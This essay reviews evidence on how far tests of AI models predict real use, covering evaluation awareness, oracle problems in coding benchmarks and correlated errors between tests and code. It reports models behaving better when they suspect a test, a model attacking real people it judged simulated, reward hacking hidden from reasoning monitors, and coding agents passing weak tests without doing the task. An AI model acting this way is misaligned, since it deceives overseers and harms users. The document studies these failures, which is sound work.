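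Suppose, as a worst case, that a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test and that nothing is known about how it behaves otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 trials, only the other 40 provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't. If none of the trials shows a failure, the failure rate in use could still be as high as about 7%, rather than the 0.3% limit that would apply if all 1,000 trials counted.

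The worst case may be far from the truth, because a model can wonder if it is in a test and still behave as it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, separates how often a model notices a test from how much its behaviour then changes. Anthropic has published a measure that falls between the two. Using tools that read a model's internal states, it judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, this still leaves out what matters most to a reader, which is whether those choices made the model look safer than it is, and by how much.

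A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used an environment designed to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut, and compared runs with and without a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used only one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The 34% may also underestimate how often Fable 5.2 would take the shortcut outside tests, since the model could have suspected a test even without the sentence.

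Fable 5.2 also took almost no shortcuts in most of the other tempting environments peralice tried. But it exploited flaws in an ordinary benchmark task. peralice has the impression that it misreports its work and exploits weak scoring about as often as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. If that is right, the near-perfect results came partly from the model recognising a particular style of test.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and take real use for a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would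 harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed the situation was not real, because it may behave the same way when it mistakes real use for a test. Good behaviour under the same belief deserves less weight, since the model may only have recognised what the testers wanted.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

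These doubts affect companies' conclusions about their most capable models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims that its developer did not intend) as "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the previous rating was "very low". One limitation Anthropic lists for its assessment is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

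In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR thought the risk was probably low, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

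The review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but the reviewers say that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

A safety argument based on limited capability depends less on what a model does when it suspects a test, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe whatever its intentions. The argument still requires that the model didn't hide its abilities from the evaluators, and Anthropic argues separately that such hiding is unlikely. The argument also has to be made again for each more capable model, and at some point it will no longer hold.

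### How far realistic tests narrow the gap

Defenders of testing reply that a mismatch is a reason to choose better conditions. Developers can take prompts from real traffic, vary the tasks, and make the test environment behave like the real one.

There is some evidence for each part of this reply. OpenAI's replay of real conversations forecast fairly common behaviour well. Varied tasks helped in the study of altered surroundings, where about 81% of the failures that researchers flagged with all the hazards present had also appeared with at least one hazard alone. A developer who tried only one change at a time would have found most of the problems, but not the 19% that seemed to need a combination. The evidence for realistic settings is that a single test with a specific value in the 21st field would have exposed CrowdStrike's fault. CrowdStrike has not published how many other faults its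 more realistic scenarios have caught.

Testing with recorded traffic works best for conditions that already exist and can be recorded. Last month's traffic can't contain a file that a company will write next month. When a model checks for signs of a test, realism also depends on what the model can detect. An environment that seems realistic to its designers may contain a detail that reveals the test, and a model's successor may detect a test that the earlier model did not.

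### What would show that the gap has closed

The most direct measurement compares the behaviour forecast from testing with behaviour in real use. Before release, the developer records how often each behaviour occurred in testing. After release, people score a random sample of real uses in the same way and compare the rates.

The samples must be large enough to reveal a difference between the failure rates in testing and in use. If each produces 10 failures in 1,000, the observed rates are identical, but the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 0.9 percentage points, so the failure rate in use could still be nearly double the rate in testing. With 1,000 failures in 100,000 on each side, the margin shrinks to 0.09 points. The developer should also compare the rates within important groups of users or tasks, since an overall average can hide a fault that affects 1% of use.

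A developer can also estimate w, the share of use that the tests never reached. Reviewers would pick real uses at random and check each against the list of tested conditions. If 299 in a row match, w is probably below 1%. This method doesn't depend on observing failures, so it can give a warning before anything goes wrong. However, the reviewers must know which differences matter. Someone checking CrowdStrike's files in June would have had to notice that the 21st field always held a wildcard, and reviewers would have had to check each new file before the company sent it out.

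To test the effect of evaluation awareness, researchers need matched cases that differ only in whether the model believes it is being tested. The gap between test and use from this cause would be closed if the model behaved the same way in both cases, within a stated margin, across many kinds of task. Fable 5.2 is far from meeting that standard, with a difference of 27 points in one environment. Even if the matched cases agreed, researchers would still need to compare test behaviour with real use, because a model may not reveal what it believes.

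All of these comparisons work for behaviour that is common enough to count and mild enough to allow. A developer can't release a model to find out whether a forecast of catastrophic harm was right, and a year without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the chance of one is small.

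## Can the check recognise a failure?

A test can run under exactly the right conditions and still miss a fault if its check doesn't detect the wrong result. When the faulty `mean` returns 2 for the list [2, 3], somebody has to know that the answer should be 2.5. Engineers call the difficulty of telling right outputs from wrong ones the oracle problem.

In a classic 1982 paper, Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if working out the right answers takes so much effort that nobody would do it in practice. Many useful programs are like this, because people often write programs to get answers they don't have. For example, engineers simulate how far a new bridge will sway because they can't calculate it by hand. Weyuker thought testers too readily accepted what she called the oracle assumption, that they could recognise a wrong output.

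*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes two mistakes that a tester who relies on an oracle can make. A miss is believing that the program passed when it did something wrong, and a false alarm is believing that it failed when it behaved properly. Making a check stricter usually reduces misses but also increases false alarms.

### Checking without the right answer

A tester who doesn't know the right answer can compare the program with another one written for the same job, which Weyuker called a pseudo-oracle. Suppose a second programmer computes the mean by updating a running average, without adding up the whole list. On a list that contains 10³⁰⁸ twice, the original function returns infinity and the new one returns 10³⁰⁸. They can't both be right, so the tester knows that at least one program is wrong, but not which one. If both programmers had started by adding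 up the list, both functions would have returned infinity and the tester would have missed the fault.

Metamorphic testing, which Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, needs only one program. The tester runs it on related inputs and checks a rule that connects the outputs. For example, doubling every number in a list should double the mean. If the code mistakenly uses integer division, [2, 3] gives 2 and [4, 6] gives 5, so the tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing either mean. But the check would miss a function that returned the median instead, because doubling every number also doubles the median.

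Such rules can also raise false alarms. Reversing a list shouldn't change its mean, but in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding them from right to left gives 0.6. The tester therefore has to allow for small differences, and will miss any fault whose effect is smaller than the allowance.

In property-based testing, the tester states something that must hold for every output and lets a tool generate random inputs. Koen Claessen and John Hughes popularised the method in 2000 with their tool QuickCheck. The mean of a list must lie between its smallest and largest entries, so a generator that produces very large numbers will expose the infinite result, and one that produces empty lists will expose the crash. This property can expose the wrong division sign only if the generator produces fractions, because rounding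 down the mean of a list of whole numbers can't take it below the smallest entry. On the list [0.5, 0.7], the faulty function returns 0, which is too low.

No rule of this kind captures whether a chatbot's reply flatters the user. Developers often have another language model grade the reply against a written description. This model can apply standards that nobody knows how to program, but its grades also need checking. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a related task, in which experienced engineers and a researcher working with AI agents each classified defects in a coding benchmark. For the types of defect that the agent-based review had flagged, the engineers' judgements overlapped with it in 74% of cases. The engineers were also more likely to call a task broken. They named tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared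 with 4.1% for the agent-based review.

### Wrong patches that pass

Coding benchmarks offer some of the best evidence about oracles, because several teams have rechecked the verdicts. In SWE-bench Verified, the oracle is a set of hidden tests from the projects' own repositories. The projects' developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, not to judge patches in general. *SWE-Proof* audited one model's passing patches and overturned the verdict on almost a third of them.

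Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the time in *SWE-ABS*. They strengthened the tests in two stages. First, a language model wrote tests to cover fix-related lines that the old tests never ran. It then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and new tests to catch them. This second stage is a form of mutation testing that uses plausible mistakes instead of simple changes such as swapped signs.

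The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.78%. The leading agent dropped from first place to fifth, and its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

One task concerned how the web framework Django passes a password to a database program. The developer's fix converts the password to text first, because the function that starts the program accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text. Yu and colleagues added a test with a password that isn't text, and 25 patches that had left out the conversion failed it.

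Yu and colleagues count all 25 as wrong. That is reasonable if a Django user may set a number as a password, but the request, as they summarise it, doesn't mention this case. They took precautions against unfair tests, such as having a model loosen any test that rejected a patch equivalent to the developer's. Even so, 19.78% is the share that stronger tests rejected. The share that is wrong could be lower if some of the new tests are too strict, or higher if other wrong patches still pass.

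A more recent audit, *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a larger share. It studied newer models on five benchmarks, including three designed to avoid weak tests. Of 4,487 passing attempts, 1,545 (34.4%) violated a requirement of the task. Counting these as failures lowered the share of all attempts solved from 50.6% to 33.2%.

The method combines two imperfect checks. An AI agent reads the request and writes tests for requirements that a particular patch may have broken. These tests might contain wrong expectations, so the agent keeps only those that the benchmark's reference solution passes. A test that the reference solution passes and the patch fails might still detect only a harmless difference, so a second agent checks that the request calls for the tested behaviour. Each rejection comes with a test that anyone can rerun.

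In one task, an agent had to produce a compressed snapshot, and the official tests checked only that it was smaller than another one. The agent's code truncated the compressed data to one byte less than the other snapshot's length. This passed the tests, although the truncated data was no longer valid compressed data. A test that tried to decompress it would have caught the problem.

The method can't detect a mistake that the reference solution shares, because the agent discards any test that the reference solution fails. The method also relies on AI agents to interpret the request.

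### Correct patches that fail

The same benchmarks also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. The reviewers found serious defects in the tests or description of about 82 problems (59.4% of those audited and 16% of the whole benchmark).

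In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the developer's own solution. One request was for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named get_annotation, which the developer had created for the fix, but that name does not appear in the request. A patch that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail at the import, before the tests checked its behaviour.

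In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the task description. In one case, a developer had fixed three bugs in a mathematics library at once. The benchmark's description covered only one, but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed the bug they had been told about and still failed.

When a test requires something the request doesn't specify, a model that has memorised the answer can still pass, which hides the defect. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. For one of them, the tests required a new parameter called edit_only, which the request didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that later versions of the software had such a parameter. The model passed because it had learned about the real fix in training, so the pass was poor evidence of how well it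 would handle a new problem.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as suspicious. The agent-based review judged 200 of these broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter did not flag, so any defects there would add to the total.

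Sound tests can give wrong results when the machinery that runs them is faulty. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) describes an easy way to detect this in archives of results on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs. Language models often reproduce the developer's fix word for word. Under the right conditions such a copy must pass, so a recorded failure means that something went wrong in the testing. On bugs where both of two models had produced copies, the archive recorded failures for 33.5% of GPT-4's copies and only 2.5% of those from a model called RepairLLaMA. Comparing the two models using those records would have been unfair to GPT-4.

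### Catching bad code without rejecting good code

A check that rejected every patch would never miss a fault, so researchers need to measure both how often a check accepts faulty patches and how often it rejects correct ones. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for tests written by AI agents. They collected 619 tasks and 82,579 patches, about 45 correct and 89 incorrect per task. An agent wrote tests from a bug report, and the researchers then ran those tests on all the patches.

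The usual standard for such tests is to fail on the buggy program and pass after the developer's fix. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests met that standard for 59.29% of the tasks. They also rejected every incorrect patch and accepted every correct one for only 57 tasks (9.21%), a share no other model exceeded.

The low figure is partly due to how strict the measure is. A set of tests with a 99% chance of judging each patch correctly, independently of the others, would still misjudge at least one of 134 patches on about 74% of tasks. A programmer checking a single patch will care more about the averages. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.57% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.12% of the incorrect patches and accepting 76.47% of the correct ones.

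These averages give a rough idea of what a verdict is worth. Suppose that half of the patches a programmer receives are correct, and ignore runs that end without a clear result:

| Tests written by | Passing patches that are correct | Failing patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75% | 24% |

A pass from GPT-5.6 Sol's tests is slightly better evidence that a patch is good, but half of the good patches fail them.

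Lu and colleagues took their labels from the benchmarks' official tests, after excluding tasks whose tests seemed weak or too narrow. Some of the disagreements are therefore between two sets of tests with different requirements. In one task, a setting in the web server Caddy had to accept several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, and so accepted a patch labelled incorrect. They also required an error message if the setting was empty, which the official tests don't, and so rejected a patch labelled correct. The bug report mentions neither the order nor the empty setting, so someone would have to decide what the server should do before judging which tests were wrong.

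### Code that works but is not secure

Stronger tests of what a program should do can still leave out what it should prevent. Suppose an agent writes a login page that builds its database query by pasting in whatever the user types. The page accepts the right password and rejects a wrong one, so it passes the two obvious tests. But an attacker can get in without a valid password by typing query code into the password box.

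Researchers have measured how often working code is unsafe by giving agents programming tasks and checking separately whether the code works and whether it is secure. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), more than 70% of the agent-written code that worked correctly contained vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) covers 105 tasks in C and C++, where mistakes in handling memory are a common source of security holes. The best agent produced code that was both correct and secure on 23.8% of the tasks.

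Those agents used older models, but the gap remains in newer ones. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six frontier models on 450 tasks and found that their code usually worked but was rarely secure.

These rates are too high to use as estimates for ordinary programming, because the tasks come from situations where security mistakes are easy to make. *SecureVibeBench* recreates situations in which human developers introduced a vulnerability, and the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* also starts from real vulnerabilities. The rates do show that, in such situations, a good score on functional tests is very weak evidence that the code is secure.

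*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents received the same task with either secure or insecure existing code. The agents tended to carry the insecure patterns into their new code, and instructions could reduce this but not prevent it. When the researchers asked them to review what they had written, the agents often recognised the vulnerability. A review that asks specifically about security can therefore catch some of these faults, even if the same model carries it out.

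### When training works against the check

A check can also stop recognising failures. Developers can look for misbehaviour in the reasoning a language model writes before it answers, but this works only as long as the model writes about what it is doing.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an accidental test of this. In a small training run that Google did not use for any released model, a penalty for reward hacking (earning a good score without properly doing the task) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

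*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results showing that the model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often it used words associated with them, fell by 61% over the course of training. Over the same period, features of the solutions that tend to go with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who relied on the model's reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking.

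If those features track the true number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made it mention them less often.

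It was one small run, so the exact figures may not hold for other models. Still, Google noticed the problem only because it had a check that didn't depend on the reasoning. The same risk exists for any score that a developer uses both to train and to judge a model, including the sycophancy score that OpenAI used as a reward for GPT-5.

### What an audit can settle, and what people have to judge

An audit can prove that a passing patch is wrong by finding an input on which the patch breaks a stated requirement. It can also show that a test is unfair by finding correct code that the test rejects. But running more tests can't show that a patch is right, for the reason Dijkstra gave.

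Nafis applies this to comparisons between two repair tools. Suppose the tools are tied except on two bugs. Tool A's patch for one and tool B's patch for the other have both passed every test, but nobody has reviewed them. If a new test shows that B's patch is wrong, A is ahead only if its own patch is right, which no test can establish. If tests show that both patches are wrong, the tools tie. A can be ranked ahead only after someone reviews its patch or proves that it is equivalent to the developer's fix.

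Nafis's own study lost time this way. Three rounds of testing took 34.7 hours of computing but couldn't settle one comparison, because the result would have been a tie if all the unknown patches were wrong. Rerunning the developer's fix took 0.8 hours and settled the comparison by showing that some recorded results were unreliable.

Reviewers can't always tell whether a patch is correct either. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier tool, PatchDiff, that looks for inputs on which an agent's patch and the developer's fix behave differently. Its reviewers could confirm that the agent's patch was wrong in only 28.6% of the cases they examined, and they couldn't judge most of the others. A request written in ordinary language leaves many of these differences in behaviour unspecified.

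People who agree about what code does may still disagree about whether it is good enough to keep. In a March 2026 study, METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers worked on three of the benchmark's twelve projects and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They could reject a change because it didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or was poor code, for example too long or inconsistent with the project's conventions.

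The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% becomes 50%. The adjusted rate was still about 24 percentage points below the score from the automated tests. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the agents' changes that pass the tests.

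That doesn't mean half of them contain a fault, since some of the rejections concerned only style or quality. METR also warns against treating the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, which a human contributor would normally do, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, on problems their projects had solved years earlier.

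METR found few cases of the opposite mistake, where tests reject a valid patch. The maintainers reviewed a small sample of patches that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems. With so few problems, the true rate could be as high as 16%. OpenAI's much higher figure for defective tasks comes from problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up.

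The 68% is a rough estimate, with a margin of about 13 points either way, because it rests on 47 changes. It also shows how much a verdict on quality depends on the reviewer, since the maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written changes, all of which someone on the same projects had once approved.

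## Do tests written by AI miss the same faults as the code?

Coding agents usually write the tests for their own code, so a single misunderstanding can end up in both. Suppose a shop wants a version of `mean` that leaves the average order blank on days without orders. The agent assumes that an empty list should give 0, writes the function that way, and adds a test that `mean([])` returns 0. The function doesn't do what the shop wanted, but the test passes, coverage is complete, and even the mutation score can be 100%, because the tests fail whenever someone alters the code.

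### What independence is worth

Suppose an agent's code is wrong on 5% of tasks, and tests like the ones it writes miss 10% of faults in general. If the agent's own mistakes are no harder for its tests to catch than anyone else's, wrong code gets through on 0.5% of tasks (5% × 10%). If every mistake comes from a misunderstanding that the agent also writes into its tests, wrong code gets through on the full 5% of tasks.

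Most real cases probably lie in between. If the tests share the misunderstanding behind a fifth of the mistakes and miss 10% of the others, the result is

5% × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 1.4%

More tests of the same kind would help, but even if they caught all the other mistakes, wrong code would still pass on 1% of tasks because of the mistakes the tests share with the code.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

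Engineers studied this problem long before AI wrote code. In N-version programming, several people separately write the same program, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The benefit depends on how often the versions fail on the same input.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

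The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with an expected number below one. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

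Their data also show what makes a good check. Version 8 failed 323 times, and version 20 failed on every one of those inputs. Version 22 was the least reliable of all, with ten times as many failures as version 20, but it was right on 287 of the 323. A tester who wanted a second program to check version 8 would have done better with the worse one, because it failed on different inputs. (Two programs can also give different wrong answers to the same input, which a comparison would still reveal.)

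About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer allowed for only one of these cases. The shared faults always involved students from both universities, so having the same teacher can't explain them.

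Separate versions still helped. When the researchers grouped the programs in threes, the groups failed about 40 times in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed about once in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed the later evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001). They also expected separate versions to improve somewhat on a single one, but found no agreement on how much.

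### The criticism and the reply

The experiment drew years of criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students. They objected that classroom programmers had written small programs with casual methods and too little testing. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, identical faults in two versions had been rare.

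In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that UCLA's programmers were students too, and that both experiments used small programs by industrial standards. Their own programs had failed less often than UCLA's in the experiments for which UCLA had published failure rates. They also explained that counting identical faults doesn't establish whether programs fail independently, because different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, can make both fail on the same input. UCLA had not published a statistical test of whether its versions failed independently.

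The most convincing part of the reply is a replication by a NASA-led group, which used 20 programs from four universities, developed with methods close to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. This addresses the complaint about methods, but doesn't show that professionals working on a large system would share faults to the same degree. Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the one program they studied, though they mention that a participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program that failed on the same inputs as one by a student with no such experience.

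They also suggested that people who write test data may make the same errors as the programmers. A 1988 study by Shimeall and Leveson, using eight versions of a program, had found that even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind shared failures.

### Independence at very low failure rates

Knight and Leveson could reject independence because their programs failed often enough for them to count the failures. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) show why the same method can't confirm independence for extremely reliable software, using a hypothetical example of three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours.

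If their failures are independent, two versions fail at the same moment about three times in 100 million hours. Suppose shared faults instead make them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who took that result as proof of independence would claim a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

AI-written code fails far more often than that, so researchers can still measure shared errors directly.

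### Tests written after the code

A language model catches fewer faults in its own code when it writes the tests in the same conversation as the code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five models had written for short Python tasks. They then asked for tests either in the same conversation as the faulty code or in a new conversation that included only the task description. Tests written in the same conversation caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new one.

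Both figures are low partly because the researchers chose faults that are hard to find. They dropped any program that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, and for each task they kept the program that failed the fewest. The gap between the two figures is more informative, and it appeared in all five models. In related experiments, asking a model to reason step by step or to verify its own tests did not close the gap. Even a deliberately vague task description led to better tests than a full description plus the code.

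Line coverage did not show which kind of test would miss more faults, because both kinds ran between 95% and 99% of the lines on average, depending on the model. Tests written from the description alone caught more faults, even though they often reached the faulty behaviour less frequently than the others. This is probably because the other tests ran the faulty behaviour and treated its wrong result as the expected answer.

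An agent can therefore make its tests somewhat more independent of its code, with little extra effort, by writing them from the request before any code exists. Even then, the models missed three-quarters of these faults. The study can't show how many of the misses came from a shared misunderstanding and how many from faults that any tester would find hard to catch. It also used smaller models, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on tasks much simpler than ordinary software projects.

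### A second model as the checker

Cost used to be the main objection to writing a program several times. Language models have made extra versions cheap. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started to experiment with many implementations of one specification. A developer could similarly have one model write the code and another write the tests.

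How much a second model helps depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, so comparing their answers would have exposed only 40% of those cases. Errors were more alike when models came from the same developer, which is a reason to choose the second model from a different one. But the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers, so the benefit may shrink as models improve.

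That study covered benchmark questions and CV screening, so the 60% may not apply to tests of code. Konstantinou and colleagues leave using an independent model to write tests for future work.

### Claude's tests compared with human ones

AI-written tests can still be good in other respects. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (Leith, August 2026) compared tests by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with tests from Django and Pandas, two large Python projects written mainly by people. Claude's tests came from Extractor, a tool of about 21,000 lines that Claude had written over several weeks. Only 22% of the times Claude wrote or edited tests followed a direct request.

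Leith scored hundreds of individual tests from each project in four ways. The first was to undo the program change that accompanied the test and see whether the test then failed. The second and third were mutation testing, first of the lines the change had touched and then of any relevant code the test runs. For the fourth, AI agents judged each test's design, such as whether it checks what its description claims, and Leith confirmed the critical flaws by hand.

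| Measure | Claude (Extractor) | Django | Pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that fail when the change is undone | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Mutation score, changed lines | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Mutation score, any relevant code | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Tests with a critical design flaw | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

"Not weaker" here means not weaker by more than a few percentage points. At 95% confidence, Claude's tests are at most 3.3 points worse than Django's on the first measure and at most 5.9 points worse on the third.

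Leith found broadly similar results for Claude's recent tests in two other projects, Quay and AWX. In Quay, 3.7% of the tests by newer Claude models had a critical flaw, compared with 10.3% of those by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models. Older studies that found AI-written tests to be poor may therefore be out of date.

The sample covers one programming language and one developer's models, and Leith thinks Claude is probably especially well trained in Python. The scoring method was the same for every project, but the programs differed, and some code is easier to test. The first measure can also be too generous. If a change added a function, undoing the change removes the function, so any test that calls it fails.

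A more serious limit for the question of shared mistakes is that Leith scored only tests that passed on the existing code. The first three measures then count that code as correct and score a test on whether it would detect a departure from it. The test that mean([]) returns 0 would do well on all three, although the shop wanted a blank. These measures are useful for showing how well the tests protect working code from later damage, but they don't show whether the code was right to begin with.

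### How many passing checks involve the bug

When an agent repairs a bug, it runs existing tests and short scripts of its own to see if the repair works. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, examined how much of this checking concerns the bug. They recorded 643 attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to fix 110 real problems in open-source projects. They then reran each check on the original buggy code and on the developer's own fix. For 2,548 checks that had passed on the agent's code, they could compare the results:

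| On the buggy code | On the developer's fix | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | 1,007 | 39.5% |
| Fails | Fails | 370 | 14.5% |
| Passes | Passes | 1,141 | 44.8% |
| Passes | Fails | 30 | 1.2% |

So 46.0% of the passing checks would also have passed before the agent fixed anything. For example, an agent might correct the division sign in `mean` and then test only `mean([2, 4])`, which already returned 3 before the fix.

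Such checks can still show that a repair has broken nothing else. They become a problem when the agent has no other evidence, which happened in 23.8% of attempts without extra prompting. That figure may overstate the problem, because Xu and Wu counted only checks that came after the agent's first edit, so reproducing the bug before editing did not count.

In another group of attempts, Xu and Wu told the agent after each passing check whether the check also passed on the buggy code. With this feedback, 13.6% of attempts ended without relevant evidence, compared with 21.4% when the agent received only a general reminder. There was no detectable increase in the share of problems solved, which was 66.8% compared with 66.0%.

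Both models in the study came from OpenAI. On 20 tasks that both attempted, GPT-5.6 Terra ended without relevant evidence in 40.5% of attempts, compared with 18.9% for Sol.

### Why the two studies don't conflict

Leith ran tests on an older version of the code, as did Xu and Wu. In Leith's study, 96.6% of Claude's tests failed on it, as they should, while in Xu and Wu's only 54% of the agent's checks did. Much of the difference probably comes from which tests they counted. Leith scored tests that Claude had saved with a particular change, and most of these were about that change. Xu and Wu counted everything the agent ran, including old tests of other behaviour. If an agent reruns a good Django test to check that it hasn't broken anything, that check falls within the 46% that didn't fail in Xu and Wu's study, though the same test could score well under Leith's method.

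Claude can therefore write tests that protect a program as well as human tests do, while a repair agent often runs checks that don't involve the bug. The studies also used models from different developers, so differences between the models may explain part of the gap.

Neither study measures shared misunderstandings directly. The closest evidence is the 370 checks that passed on the agent's repair but failed on both the buggy code and the developer's fix. Xu and Wu attribute these results to details of the agent's implementation, but they could also occur if the agent misread the bug report and based both its repair and its check on that misreading.

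### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent can also understand a task and still write code that passes the tests without doing what the user asked. *Building to the Test* (2026), a controlled study cited by Xu and Wu, found that agents can pass every visible check without making the requested component do any real work in the program.

The best recent figure for the wider problem comes from the *TESTJACK* audit, which found that 34.4% of passing attempts violated a requirement of the task. All of these violations leave the user with faulty code that passed the tests, but they include honest mistakes, so agents knowingly settled for passing the tests in only some of them.

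The risk is greater if the agent can write or change the tests that decide whether it has succeeded. Tests that the agent can't see or edit reduce this risk. But if another copy of the same model wrote those tests, it may have misunderstood the task in the same way as the agent.

### An experiment to measure shared blind spots

Researchers could measure the overlap by running every model's tests on every model's mistakes. They would need several hundred tasks for which people had decided what correct code must do, without help from the models. Models from different developers would each write programs and, in separate conversations, write tests from the task description alone. A test would count as catching a fault only if it also accepted a correct program.

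With two models, A and B, the results might look like this invented example:

| Who made the mistake | Caught by A's tests | Caught by B's tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 75% |
| B | 80% | 65% |

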